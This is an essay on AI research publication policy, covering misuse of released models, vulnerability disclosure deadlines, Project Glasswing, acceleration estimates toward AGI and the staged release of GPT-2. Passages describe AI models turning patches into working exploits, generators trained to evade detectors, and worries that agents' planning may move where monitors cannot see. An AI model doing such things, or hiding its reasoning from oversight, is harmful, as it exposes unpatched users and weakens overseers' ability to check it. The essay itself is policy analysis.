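Software flaws are unusually well suited to publication. The maker can often write a patch (a change to the code that removes the flaw) within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a flaw themselves, since new ones turn up constantly and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. AI researchers who defended open publication in 2019 applied the same reasoning to AI. Shevlane and Dafoe think it often fails there, because misuse of AI tends to exploit people's habits, which a software update can't change.

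In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Telling the public to be suspicious also has a drawback, because people may start to doubt true information too.

Software that detects AI-generated material might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. In tests of Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news articles, the articles left after its detector had filtered out those it recognised were harder to catch unless the detector trained on many of them. Detecting cloned voices might also require monitoring private calls, and would sometimes flag real people as fakes.

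Shevlane and Dafoe add that the defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers. Such a company is more able than most attackers to discover a method on its own, so it gains less from the method being published. They tentatively conclude that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They do not measure how often this happens.

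Much of the concern in 2026 is about AI that attacks software, which can be patched. That weakens the contrast between social habits and code, but publishing a method for finding flaws is still different from publishing a single flaw. If a model can find thousands of flaws, somebody has to write and distribute thousands of patches.

### The case for giving defenders the tools

Rowan Zellers, who helped build Grover, defended its release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019). The largest version had cost only $35,000 to train, so he expected serious propagandists to train something bigger instead of using his. Defenders needed the model itself because, with further training, it could distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy, depending on the assumptions about the attacker. Zellers thought that letting researchers query the model without seeing its weights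 would either fail to keep attackers out or hinder defensive work.

Salesforce released the full weights of its CTRL language model on similar grounds. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, had at first thought such models were not dangerous, and so criticised OpenAI for holding back GPT-2. By the time his own team published, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they made openness more important. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares the release to information security research, where defenders need access to the tools that attackers might use.

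The argument about cost is the stronger of the two. Suppose attackers in the voice-cloning case already had a 0.35 chance (*p*₀) of using the method without the paper. Harm would then be 0.315 with secrecy and 0.28 with publication, even though the defences are no better than before. So the disagreement is largely about *p*₀. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that it is a mistake to look only at the most capable attackers, since many others have less money and expertise. They also distinguish between reproducing a model from a paper and having the idea in the first place, which far fewer people could do.

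Zellers's own practice was more cautious than his argument might suggest. His team published the code and the smaller models, but at first gave the largest only to research teams that applied for it, more than 30 in all. He also wanted the field to discourage the premature release of attacks without defences. The detection figures need caution too. Zellers thought long articles were easy to detect partly because the models of the time made mistakes over several paragraphs.

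### Shorter deadlines for software flaws

Computer security had its own dispute about publication long before language models. As Google (2010) described it, advocates of "responsible disclosure" wanted to give software vendors time to fix a flaw before the public heard about it. Advocates of "full disclosure" wanted to tell everyone at once, because attackers might already be using the flaw and publicity would make the vendor hurry. The usual compromise became a 90-day deadline for fixing the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used this deadline, and Security Magazine reported at the start of 2020 that vendors fixed 97.7% of the flaws the team reported within it.

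The compromise assumes that nobody else will find the flaw in those 90 days, which has become much less safe to assume. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, have several times seen a researcher independently find a flaw that AI tools had already identified. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company's reward programme for flaws has received 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, though part of that increase may just mean that more people are sending reports. The Decoder describes a case in which others independently found and published the same type of flaw within hours of the start of an agreed secrecy period. No distributor of the software had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

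Patches also reveal more than they used to. Someone who compares the old code with the new can see what was wrong, and then attack computers that have not yet installed the update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could do this. The Decoder reported that Claude Mythos Preview, given patches for 18 flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, produced eight working attacks in about twelve hours. The first was ready within an hour of the patch becoming public, 18 days before the repaired version of Firefox reached users. Criminals have begun to do the same. According to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google and its security firm Mandiant found at least one operation that turned a new patch into an attack with no human involved.

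Project Zero responded in November 2026 by ending the extra 30 days it had given users to install a patch. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the disclosure deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days if they are serious and 45 if they are not. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic explains that when one model can find a flaw, other models are increasingly likely to find it too.

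Publishing sooner can be right even as the situation gets worse. Suppose rediscovery raises the software attacker's chance without publication from 0.2 to 0.5, and slow patching means that defences prevent only 50% of the harm after publication instead of 90%. Under the formula, harm is then 0.45 with secrecy and 0.30 with publication. Publication is still the better choice, but the harm is five times the 0.06 in the original example.

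Vendors fear that shorter deadlines will expose flaws before they can fix them, and force them to handle Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins told ITPro that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Hurried patches can also break things. Hackaday cites a Reuters report in which experts and US officials blamed such patches for recent failures at banks and airlines, although Microsoft's large outage in November came from a change it had made months earlier.

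The large increase in newly discovered software flaws has not so far led to a comparable increase in exploited ones. By late November 2026, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, had counted 100,000 published that year and found evidence that attackers had used 1,363 of them. Its researcher Patrick Garrity told Open Source Security (2026) in August that the number of exploited flaws was not growing from year to year. These figures are a reason to doubt the more alarming predictions, but they include only exploitation that someone noticed. They also give a flaw used against one company the same weight as a flaw used against thousands.

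### Giving the strongest models to defenders first

A developer can try to favour defenders by letting them use a model before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, and it added roughly 150 more in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI also delayed public access to GPT-6 Astra, but the detailed figures on what a head start achieves come from Glasswing.

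Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) reports that the first partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Companies using a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes that speed largely to the companies repairing their own code.

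Open-source software is harder to repair because its maintainers are often volunteers. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched 75. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all severities across 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws.

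VulnCheck's Garrity, however, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The ledger also had 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports Anthropic sent him and concluded that 19 were not security flaws and six others were real but minor.

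Part of the difference between 629 and 217 may come from uncounted fixes, since Anthropic had warned in May that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Many reports were also recent. The ledger had grown by 4,613 entries since September, so maintainers had had little time to fix the newer flaws. But the ledger already held about 2,100 reported flaws in September, and the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 since then. Unless the ledger is badly out of date, maintainers were not keeping up with the older reports either.

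A head start therefore seems to have helped organisations that can repair their own software much more than volunteer projects. None of these figures measures how many attacks the programme prevented. The programme could even increase the danger for a while, because each new patch reveals a flaw to attackers before every user has installed it. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, pointed out that some of this delay occurs before users can do anything, when companies that build products on another company's software have not yet passed on its fix. Some suppliers are trying to shorten the delay. Canonical, for example, lets paying Ubuntu customers install patches written by AI before its engineers have finished checking them.

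### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner expects any attempt to keep a dangerous capability from spreading to fail eventually, because matching a given level of performance quickly becomes less expensive once someone has reached it, even though the cost of building the best model keeps rising. A capability that first needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a good home computer a couple of years later. A government trying to stop terrorists from ever having it would have to watch a growing number of people and would succeed less often.

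Toner proposes treating the interval as an "adaptation buffer", in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Preparation need not involve AI. Her examples include helping power and water operators improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had similarly recommended reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread, alongside efforts to limit its spread. In the formula, this means accepting that *p* will rise and working to raise *d* first.

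She supports keeping the newest models private for a time because that lengthens the buffer, and she wants better forecasts so that preparation can begin earlier. Applied to research, her argument suggests that delaying publication helps most when defenders know about the danger and can act on it in the meantime. It also suggests that publishing cheaper training methods, even those with no obvious criminal use, can shorten the buffer by lowering the price of capabilities that only a few companies have now.

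The buffer may still be too short. Toner acknowledges that a new technique could suddenly make already-public models much better at hacking, and that several threats might arrive at once. The Glasswing figures support her concern. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, which leaves little time for volunteers who still haven't patched the flaws they know about.

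### Why AGI does not fit the framework

Toner excludes the risk of an AI takeover from her argument. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the hands of criminals, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe limit their main analysis to deliberate misuse and also leave out wider effects such as military instability.

They do suggest in an appendix that the framework could be extended to accidents. Careless users would take the place of attackers, and the main defence would be to fix the technology itself. A team whose text generator produced obscene material could delay publication until it fixed the problem. That works when the team can observe the fault and knows roughly how to correct it. Nobody has shown that they could correct a serious misalignment in AGI, so there is no sound basis for estimating *d* in that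 case.

It is also unclear whom *p* should describe. Rival laboratories are the readers best able to use a cheaper training method, and they are both attackers and defenders, since they might build the dangerous system while working on defences against it. If defences against a misaligned AGI would fail whether or not a method was public, *d* is close to zero in both cases, and the comparison depends only on whether *p*₁ is larger than *p*₀. That means asking whether publication makes it more likely that someone will build such a system before anyone knows how to control it, which records of fraud and counts of patched software can't show.

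## Does publishing bring AGI closer?

The acceleration argument against publishing capabilities research runs as follows.

1. AI systems improve because developers use more computation, more or better data, and better methods.
2. A laboratory's chips and data stay with the laboratory, but a published method reaches everyone who can read the paper.
3. More groups then use the method and build on it, so the whole field moves faster than if only the discoverer had it.
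4. AGI therefore arrives sooner, and people have less time to learn how to control it.

Few people dispute the first two steps. The disagreement is about how much faster the field moves, and for how long. The last step also assumes that safety research does not speed up by the same amount. Bostrom suggests it wouldn't, because safety researchers are likely to share their work anyway and so have less to gain from a general increase in openness than capabilities researchers do.

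### Who makes the argument

Anthropic withheld most of its capabilities research in 2023 because, it wrote, "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It was also cautious about showing what its models could do, so after training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research and released it to the public only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The 2023 statement was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) calls for laws requiring frontier developers to publish test results, safety frameworks and regular risk reports. Developers could publish all of these without revealing their training methods.

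Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, changed his mind about openness and told The Verge that the company had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, according to FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* (2023). If AGI is going to be extremely powerful, he said, "it just does not make sense to open-source". Companies also had commercial motives for withholding research. Google had just told its researchers that they could publish only after the company had used their findings in its products.

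Sutskever has since left OpenAI, which now publishes some measurements of how well its models predict text. In its late-2026 post on pretraining, OpenAI acknowledged that publishing them helps competitors see where it stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. The post's author also wants developers to agree on a level of predictive accuracy that none of them will exceed until they can monitor their models better.

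In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go furthest, calling on governments to outlaw the publication of research into more powerful and efficient AI. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. Scher's 2026 paper on verifying research restrictions comes from the institute where both men work.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues make a more moderate case in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023). They think the release of GPT-3 probably helped similar models spread by attracting publicity, revealing technical insights and encouraging open-source tools. They also point out that publishing a result, unlike withholding it, can't be undone. But they expect stricter publication policies to change the date of AGI only slightly, and give more weight to the effect on races between laboratories.

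### Better methods help leaders as well as followers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders can reach levels no one has reached before. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already described the same two effects for methods that need less data.

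The access effect can be large. Training a model to classify ImageNet pictures with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but $5 by 2021, because hardware got cheaper and algorithms improved.

Suppose a dangerous capability appears once a model reaches a certain level of performance. The biggest spender reaches that level first. After further improvements, a medium-sized company can reach it too, and eventually an individual can. By then the biggest spender is much further ahead, so Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to keep their advantage even if everyone uses the same methods. The exception is a task with a performance ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and further improvement hardly mattered.

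The performance effect therefore influences when the first AGI arrives, and the access effect influences how many organisations can build one soon afterwards. Both depend on who has the method. A leading laboratory still uses the methods it keeps secret, so its secrecy mainly slows the laboratories behind it and does little to postpone an AGI that it would have been the first to build. But if a university team withholds a method that no frontier laboratory has found, it may delay all of them.

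University teams can make discoveries that matter at the frontier. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s, the Nvidia chips widely used for AI. Many universities could obtain that much capacity.

### How fast methods improve

Effective computation is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods, so it reflects both more computing power and better methods. If a laboratory uses five times as much computation and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective computation grows 15-fold.

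The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, estimates that the computation used to train the largest models grows about 5-fold a year. It cites a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 2- to 6-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that effective computation grows 10- to 30-fold a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress by comparing models' capabilities with their training computation and release dates. Its central estimate is that the computation needed for a given capability falls 6-fold a year, but results for different families of models range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The central estimate is 9-fold for the models with the most efficient methods of their time.

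These averages hide large differences between methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an earlier estimate that language-model training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements cut the computation needed by a factor of less than 1.5. All the changes combined, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

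The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at about 77-fold for the amounts of computation used in 2017 and, by extrapolation, 352-fold for those used in 2023. The other large gain came from a 2022 result known as Chinchilla, which showed that developers should increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this improved efficiency 3.7-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains the researchers could reconstruct.

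These estimates are uncertain because the largest model in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the figures for 2023 extrapolate the trend to far more computation. The work also leaves out most developments since 2023, including the use of reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

If the general pattern holds, it counts against part of the acceleration argument. Most papers on training methods offer small savings, and readers without huge computing budgets can't obtain the largest ones. But publishing could still bring AGI closer, because frontier laboratories benefit most. The pattern also makes case-by-case review harder. A method that looks unremarkable in a small experiment may turn out to be as important as the transformer, and neither its authors nor a reviewer could tell without an expensive test.

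### How much sooner could one paper bring AGI?

A simple calculation gives a sense of the scale. Suppose AGI, or any other capability, requires a certain amount of effective computation, which grows by a factor *g* each year. A new method that reduces the computation needed by a factor *s* brings the capability forward by

ln *s* / ln *g* years.

If *g* is 15 and *s* is 1.5, a larger saving than most of the improvements tested by Gundlach and colleagues provided, the result is ln 1.5 / ln 15 = 0.15 years, or about 55 days. The table shows how the answer changes with the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, assuming that training computation grows 5-fold a year. The last column shows the results for a method as valuable as Chinchilla.

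| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in effective computation | Time saved by a 1.5-fold method | Time saved by a 3.7-fold method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1-fold** (lowest estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 5-fold | 92 days | 297 days |
| **2-fold** (low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 10-fold | 64 days | 207 days |
| **3-fold** (illustration) | 15-fold | 55 days | 176 days |
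| **6-fold** (central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 30-fold | 44 days | 140 days |
| **50-fold** (highest estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 250-fold | 27 days | 86 days |

At 6-fold growth, the best current estimate, the 55 days become 44. The faster the field is already moving, the less time any one method saves. A discovery as large as the transformer would still matter a great deal, since even at 15-fold growth a 77-fold saving amounts to about 19 months.

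All these figures are upper limits, because they assume that no laboratory close to AGI already has the method and that such a laboratory can use it immediately. They also apply only while the method would otherwise have stayed unknown. If other researchers would have found it after six months and AGI is four years away, everyone will have the method by the time AGI arrives, whether or not the first team publishes it. The direct gain is then zero, and the only gain comes from any further discoveries people make because they had the method six months earlier.

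Consistently withholding results has more effect than withholding one paper. If methods become 3 times as efficient each year, a laboratory that received every new method a year late would have methods a third as efficient as the newest ones. With effective computation growing 15-fold a year, that would put the laboratory about 148 days behind. Secrecy might also slow discovery, because researchers would have less to build on. If algorithmic progress fell from 3-fold to 2-fold a year, a 1,000-fold increase in effective computation would take 3 years instead of about 2.6, a delay of more than five months. Nobody knows whether secrecy would have an effect of that size.

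Bostrom was unsure whether a general rule of openness would speed up AI development, because companies that can't profit exclusively from their ideas may spend less on looking for new ones. He thought one developer voluntarily sharing more of its basic research was more likely to speed up progress, since this would not weaken other developers' incentives.

### Openness and the closeness of the race

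Bostrom's larger worry was that openness would narrow the gap between rivals. Developers with the same algorithms would differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them could work near the frontier.

He imagines a team whose AI system works but which needs another six months to design and test a way of controlling it, while a less careful rival is close behind. A similar problem arises if the safe version of a system runs much more slowly than the unsafe one. The more competitors there are, the more likely at least one will go ahead without adequate protection.

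The formula above shows how publication could leave the leader too little time for safety work. Suppose the leader has twice as much computation as its nearest rival and methods three times as efficient, so its effective computation is six times as large. At 15-fold growth, the rival is about eight months behind, and the leader has time for the six months of safety work. If the leader publishes its methods, only the 2-fold advantage in computation remains, and the rival is three months behind. The leader's own progress has not changed, but it can no longer finish the safety work without being overtaken.

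If a laboratory that is behind publishes, the effect could be the opposite. The leader's lead grows if it learns from its rivals' papers while withholding its own methods. The consequences of withholding therefore depend on which laboratory does it, even if the methods are equally powerful.

A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose. A laboratory might instead spend eight months making its system more capable, or might never believe that its lead is secure enough to stop. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that keeping knowledge within a few companies helps only if those companies are relatively responsible. Bostrom points out that a closer race also reduces the chance that one small group will control advanced AI and keep its benefits.

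Bostrom accepted that openness might do little harm while the dangerous stage was still far off, since the information would have spread anyway before that stage arrived. A developer could publish early and stop later. But if everyone knows that it may stop, its earlier openness does not convincingly commit it to sharing AGI. The developer would also have to recognise when to stop. If the burst of discoveries that OpenAI's post describes as conceivable in 2027 happens, researchers can no longer count on having a long time for the effects of publication to fade.

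### Do the leading laboratories already know?

Frontier laboratories employ many of the best researchers and can run experiments that nobody else can afford. They may therefore know a method long before someone outside publishes it. If there is an 80% chance that the laboratory closest to AGI already has the 1.5-fold method, the expected effect of publication falls from 55 days to 11.

It is hard to tell whether 80% is too high or too low, since the companies don't disclose what they know. Some ideas do occur to several groups at about the same time, as the measured rediscovery times in the next section show. Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to make many algorithmic discoveries first. By 2023 they thought methods spread mainly through employees who changed companies.

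However, published work can evidently matter even between the strongest competitors. OpenAI built its models on Google's published transformer, and FOX Business reported that Google restricted publication partly because it feared that its papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT. Google was one of the richest research organisations in the world, and OpenAI was already a leading laboratory.

The objection is also weaker for laboratories just behind the frontier. Wasil and colleagues think the Chinchilla paper may have increased the number of organisations able to build powerful language models. Even if the leading laboratory learns nothing from a publication, several others can use it to narrow the gap, which is the effect that worried Bostrom most.

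### Would delay lead to a sudden jump later?

Slowing one kind of progress may leave easy improvements that someone could later make all at once. Researchers call these unused improvements an overhang. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whose evaluation team later became METR, used the idea in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023).

Christiano was writing mainly about the abilities and limits of agents built from language models. Companies were then investing billions of dollars in larger models and far less in turning them into agents. If that continued, a small investment in agents might later produce a large and sudden improvement. Working on agents now would achieve some of the easy improvements earlier, so any later jump would be smaller.

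He guessed that speeding up progress by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, though he thought anything from 0 to 0.9 days was reasonable. He also guessed that a day of preparation is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers can study the real dangers and governments are more willing to act. On those figures, the day lost now and the half-day gained later cancel out. These are one person's guesses, but they show how progress could speed up today without reducing the useful time for safety.

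The argument is weaker for publishing a cheaper training method, because Christiano thought overhang mattered more for agents than for model efficiency, where investment was already high. His strongest reason for sharing was that better public knowledge of what models can do would help developers and governments take suitable precautions. A laboratory could provide that knowledge by publishing test results while keeping its training methods secret.

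The effect of secrecy also depends on who is already using the withheld improvements. If a laboratory withholds a method but uses it in every new model, its rivals' capabilities could still jump when they learn the method, but its own would not. If a leak gave rivals five methods at once, each worth a 1.5-fold saving, and the savings multiplied perfectly, they would gain about nine months of progress at 15-fold annual growth. Gundlach and colleagues found that savings overlap, so the real jump would probably be smaller. A ban on the research itself could create a larger overhang, because nobody would use the improvements until the ban ended or someone broke it.

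Christiano assumed that better agents would be relatively safe because he expected them to break their work into steps that people could follow. Some replies to his post questioned this. One critic expected developers to train agents on whole tasks by reinforcement learning instead, so that more of the planning would happen inside the model, where people can't see it. OpenAI's 2026 post gives the critic some support. Its author expects the main ways of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable, and wants a successor to monitoring the model's written reasoning.

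Another reply was based on what people would have done anyway. It is easier to defend testing a risky kind of agent under controlled conditions when others are about to build it than to defend building a better one that nobody else would have tried. The same test applies to published methods, so the overhang argument again raises the problem of estimating how long others would take to rediscover them.

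### When AI systems do the research

AI systems now contribute to their own development, although people still do much of the work. Automation explains only a smaller part of OpenAI's rapid progress in 2026, but the company reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect.

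Automated research would probably shorten the time it takes to rediscover a withheld method. A laboratory could assign many copies of a model to look for a method that a competitor was hiding, especially if it knew the method existed. The benefits of secrecy would then disappear sooner.

Secrecy would also gain less calendar time if the whole field moved faster. Suppose automation raised the growth of effective computation from 15-fold to 100-fold a year. Withholding a method that multiplies effective computation by 1.5 would then gain 32 days instead of 55. The leader with six times its rival's effective computation would be less than five months ahead instead of eight. Even if it kept every method secret, its lead would be too short for Bostrom's six months of safety work.

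However, the 55-day calculation could underestimate the effect of publishing a method that makes models much better at AI research, because it leaves out the discoveries that follow from the method. A laboratory that trained a better AI researcher two months early could use it to find further improvements during those two months, and might keep some of that advantage even after its rivals had found the original method.

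The possible size of the effect depends partly on whether the research is limited by ideas or by computing power. Scher notes that researchers disagree about this and that the public evidence doesn't settle it. If ideas are the limit, publishing one good idea could speed up every laboratory that has AI systems capable of doing research. If computing power is the limit, those systems will produce more ideas than the laboratories have chips to test. Rivals would then gain more from detailed results, including those of failed experiments, because they could skip some tests that need a lot of computing power.

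## What happened when AI developers withheld results?

A few cases since 2019 give some idea of how long others take to rediscover a withheld result. The best documented is OpenAI's GPT-2, because the company announced what it was withholding, explained why, and published its own tests as it released the model in stages.

### GPT-2: four releases in nine months

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It had a similar design to its predecessor, GPT, and was over ten times the size. It could write a coherent page or more, but it also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

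OpenAI released the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, along with a technical paper and code for generating text. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use the model for misleading news, impersonation, abuse, spam and phishing. The company called the decision an experiment and admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

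These precautions dealt only with misuse. Any rival laboratory could learn from the paper that the same kind of model improved greatly with more parameters and text. OpenAI wrote that the techniques were so central to AI that nobody could control research on them without slowing the whole field.

| Version of GPT-2 | Public release | Share of full size | Credibility of its news stories (out of 10) |
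|---|---|---|---|
| **124 million parameters** | February 2019 | 8% | Not in the survey |
| **355 million** | May 2019 | 23% | 6.07 |
| **774 million** | August 2019 | 50% | 6.72 |
| **1.5 billion** | November 2019 | 100% | 6.91 |

Between releases, OpenAI gave the larger versions to four outside research groups, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the legal agreements took extensive negotiation. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that the partners had quantified threats that were previously speculative.

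### Tests of credibility and detection

The credibility scores come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell, who worked with OpenAI. In their first test, they gave GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article, had it write the rest, and picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored about 75%, statistically similar to the real article. In August, OpenAI reported a wider gap in one group of readers, 72% for GPT-2 and 83% for the newspaper. According to the methods appendix to *All the News that’s Fit to Fabricate* (2020), each version of the story had 125 readers in the first stage, so a single percentage could be off by about eight points.

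The scores in the table are from a second test, in which a script removed obviously faulty outputs and nobody picked the best ones. Readers often noticed errors and explained them away, because a story's plausibility mattered more to them than its accuracy. OpenAI said the small difference between the two largest versions made it more inclined to release the full model.

That reasoning would let a developer release almost anything in enough steps, because it compares each version only with the one before. The last step added only 0.19 points, but the full model scored 0.84 points more than the version released in May.

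OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. A simple program that looked at words and pairs of words was right 88% of the time for text from the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would have scored 50%. Those figures rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 chose only from the 40 most likely next words. Another detector used GPT-2's own word probabilities, and its accuracy fell from 83–85% to 76% after researchers trained the generator further on Amazon reviews. OpenAI's best detector identified the largest version's text about 95% of the time.

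OpenAI thought a detector in everyday use would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, because most text is genuine. Suppose a website receives a million posts and a model wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds catches 9,500 of the fakes but also wrongly flags 49,500 posts written by people. At 99.9%, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990.

OpenAI built the best detector from RoBERTa, a Facebook model designed to analyse text rather than write it, and found that RoBERTa worked better than a GPT-2 model of the same size. This bears on the argument that defenders need the generator itself, which Grover's makers had used to justify releasing their model. Defenders still needed samples of GPT-2's writing to train a detector, but OpenAI had published those in May, about 250,000 for each version and setting.

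Openness also helped because OpenAI's best defence depended partly on other people's attempt to undo its secrecy. RoBERTa was trained partly on OpenWebText, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Two students had built that dataset to imitate the one OpenAI was withholding.

### The replications

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students who had never worked on language models before, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard test sets.

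The students adapted Grover's published code and kept most of its settings. Preparing the data took more guesswork because OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its own, and their attempts to contact the company failed. Like OpenAI, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. They then wrote their own rules for removing duplicates and poor text.

They published because so many people could do the same work. In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the disclosure of software flaws, which is often delayed by only about a month.

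Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, instead withheld his own replication. He had announced that he would release it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Addendum*, an evaluation of the model, he explained that even an imperfect copy could save someone a good deal of computation in building a better one.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had released a full-size model. The model stayed out of public hands only as long as every group chose to withhold it, which ended when one of them disagreed.

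Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop earlier language models, had roughly predicted this the day after the announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that 80 graphics chips could train the model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Eight chips could do it in ten months for about $20,000. He expected a replication to take at least a couple of months and thought the delay was useful. But he thought the most likely abuser was a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, which could easily afford the cost. Withholding the model would instead shut out small organisations that might have helped to build defences. He did not know which consideration should carry more weight.

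Six months is therefore how long it took to rebuild a model whose design was already public. If OpenAI had also kept the paper secret, the students would have had to discover that the approach worked before they could copy it.

### The critics and the benefit of hindsight

In 2019, many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some called its decision to withhold the model a publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no side on that decision but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

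Hugh Zhang made a fuller case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished technologies that destroy, such as nuclear weapons, from technologies that deceive. People who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored photograph, whereas knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it. Zhang therefore wanted the public to see what text generators could do. He accepted a short delay for the more dangerous deceptive tools, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one of them. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

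OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code and only a few explicit plans. By mid-May, there was less of this discussion. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the launch had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have given some people the idea. They also acknowledged that they were unlikely to see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing.

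*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay looking back on GPT-2 by Jack Clark, who helped announce the model and was by then at Anthropic. Clark thought that well-informed forecasts of AI risks eventually come true, but that forecasters judge their timing, scale and severity poorly.

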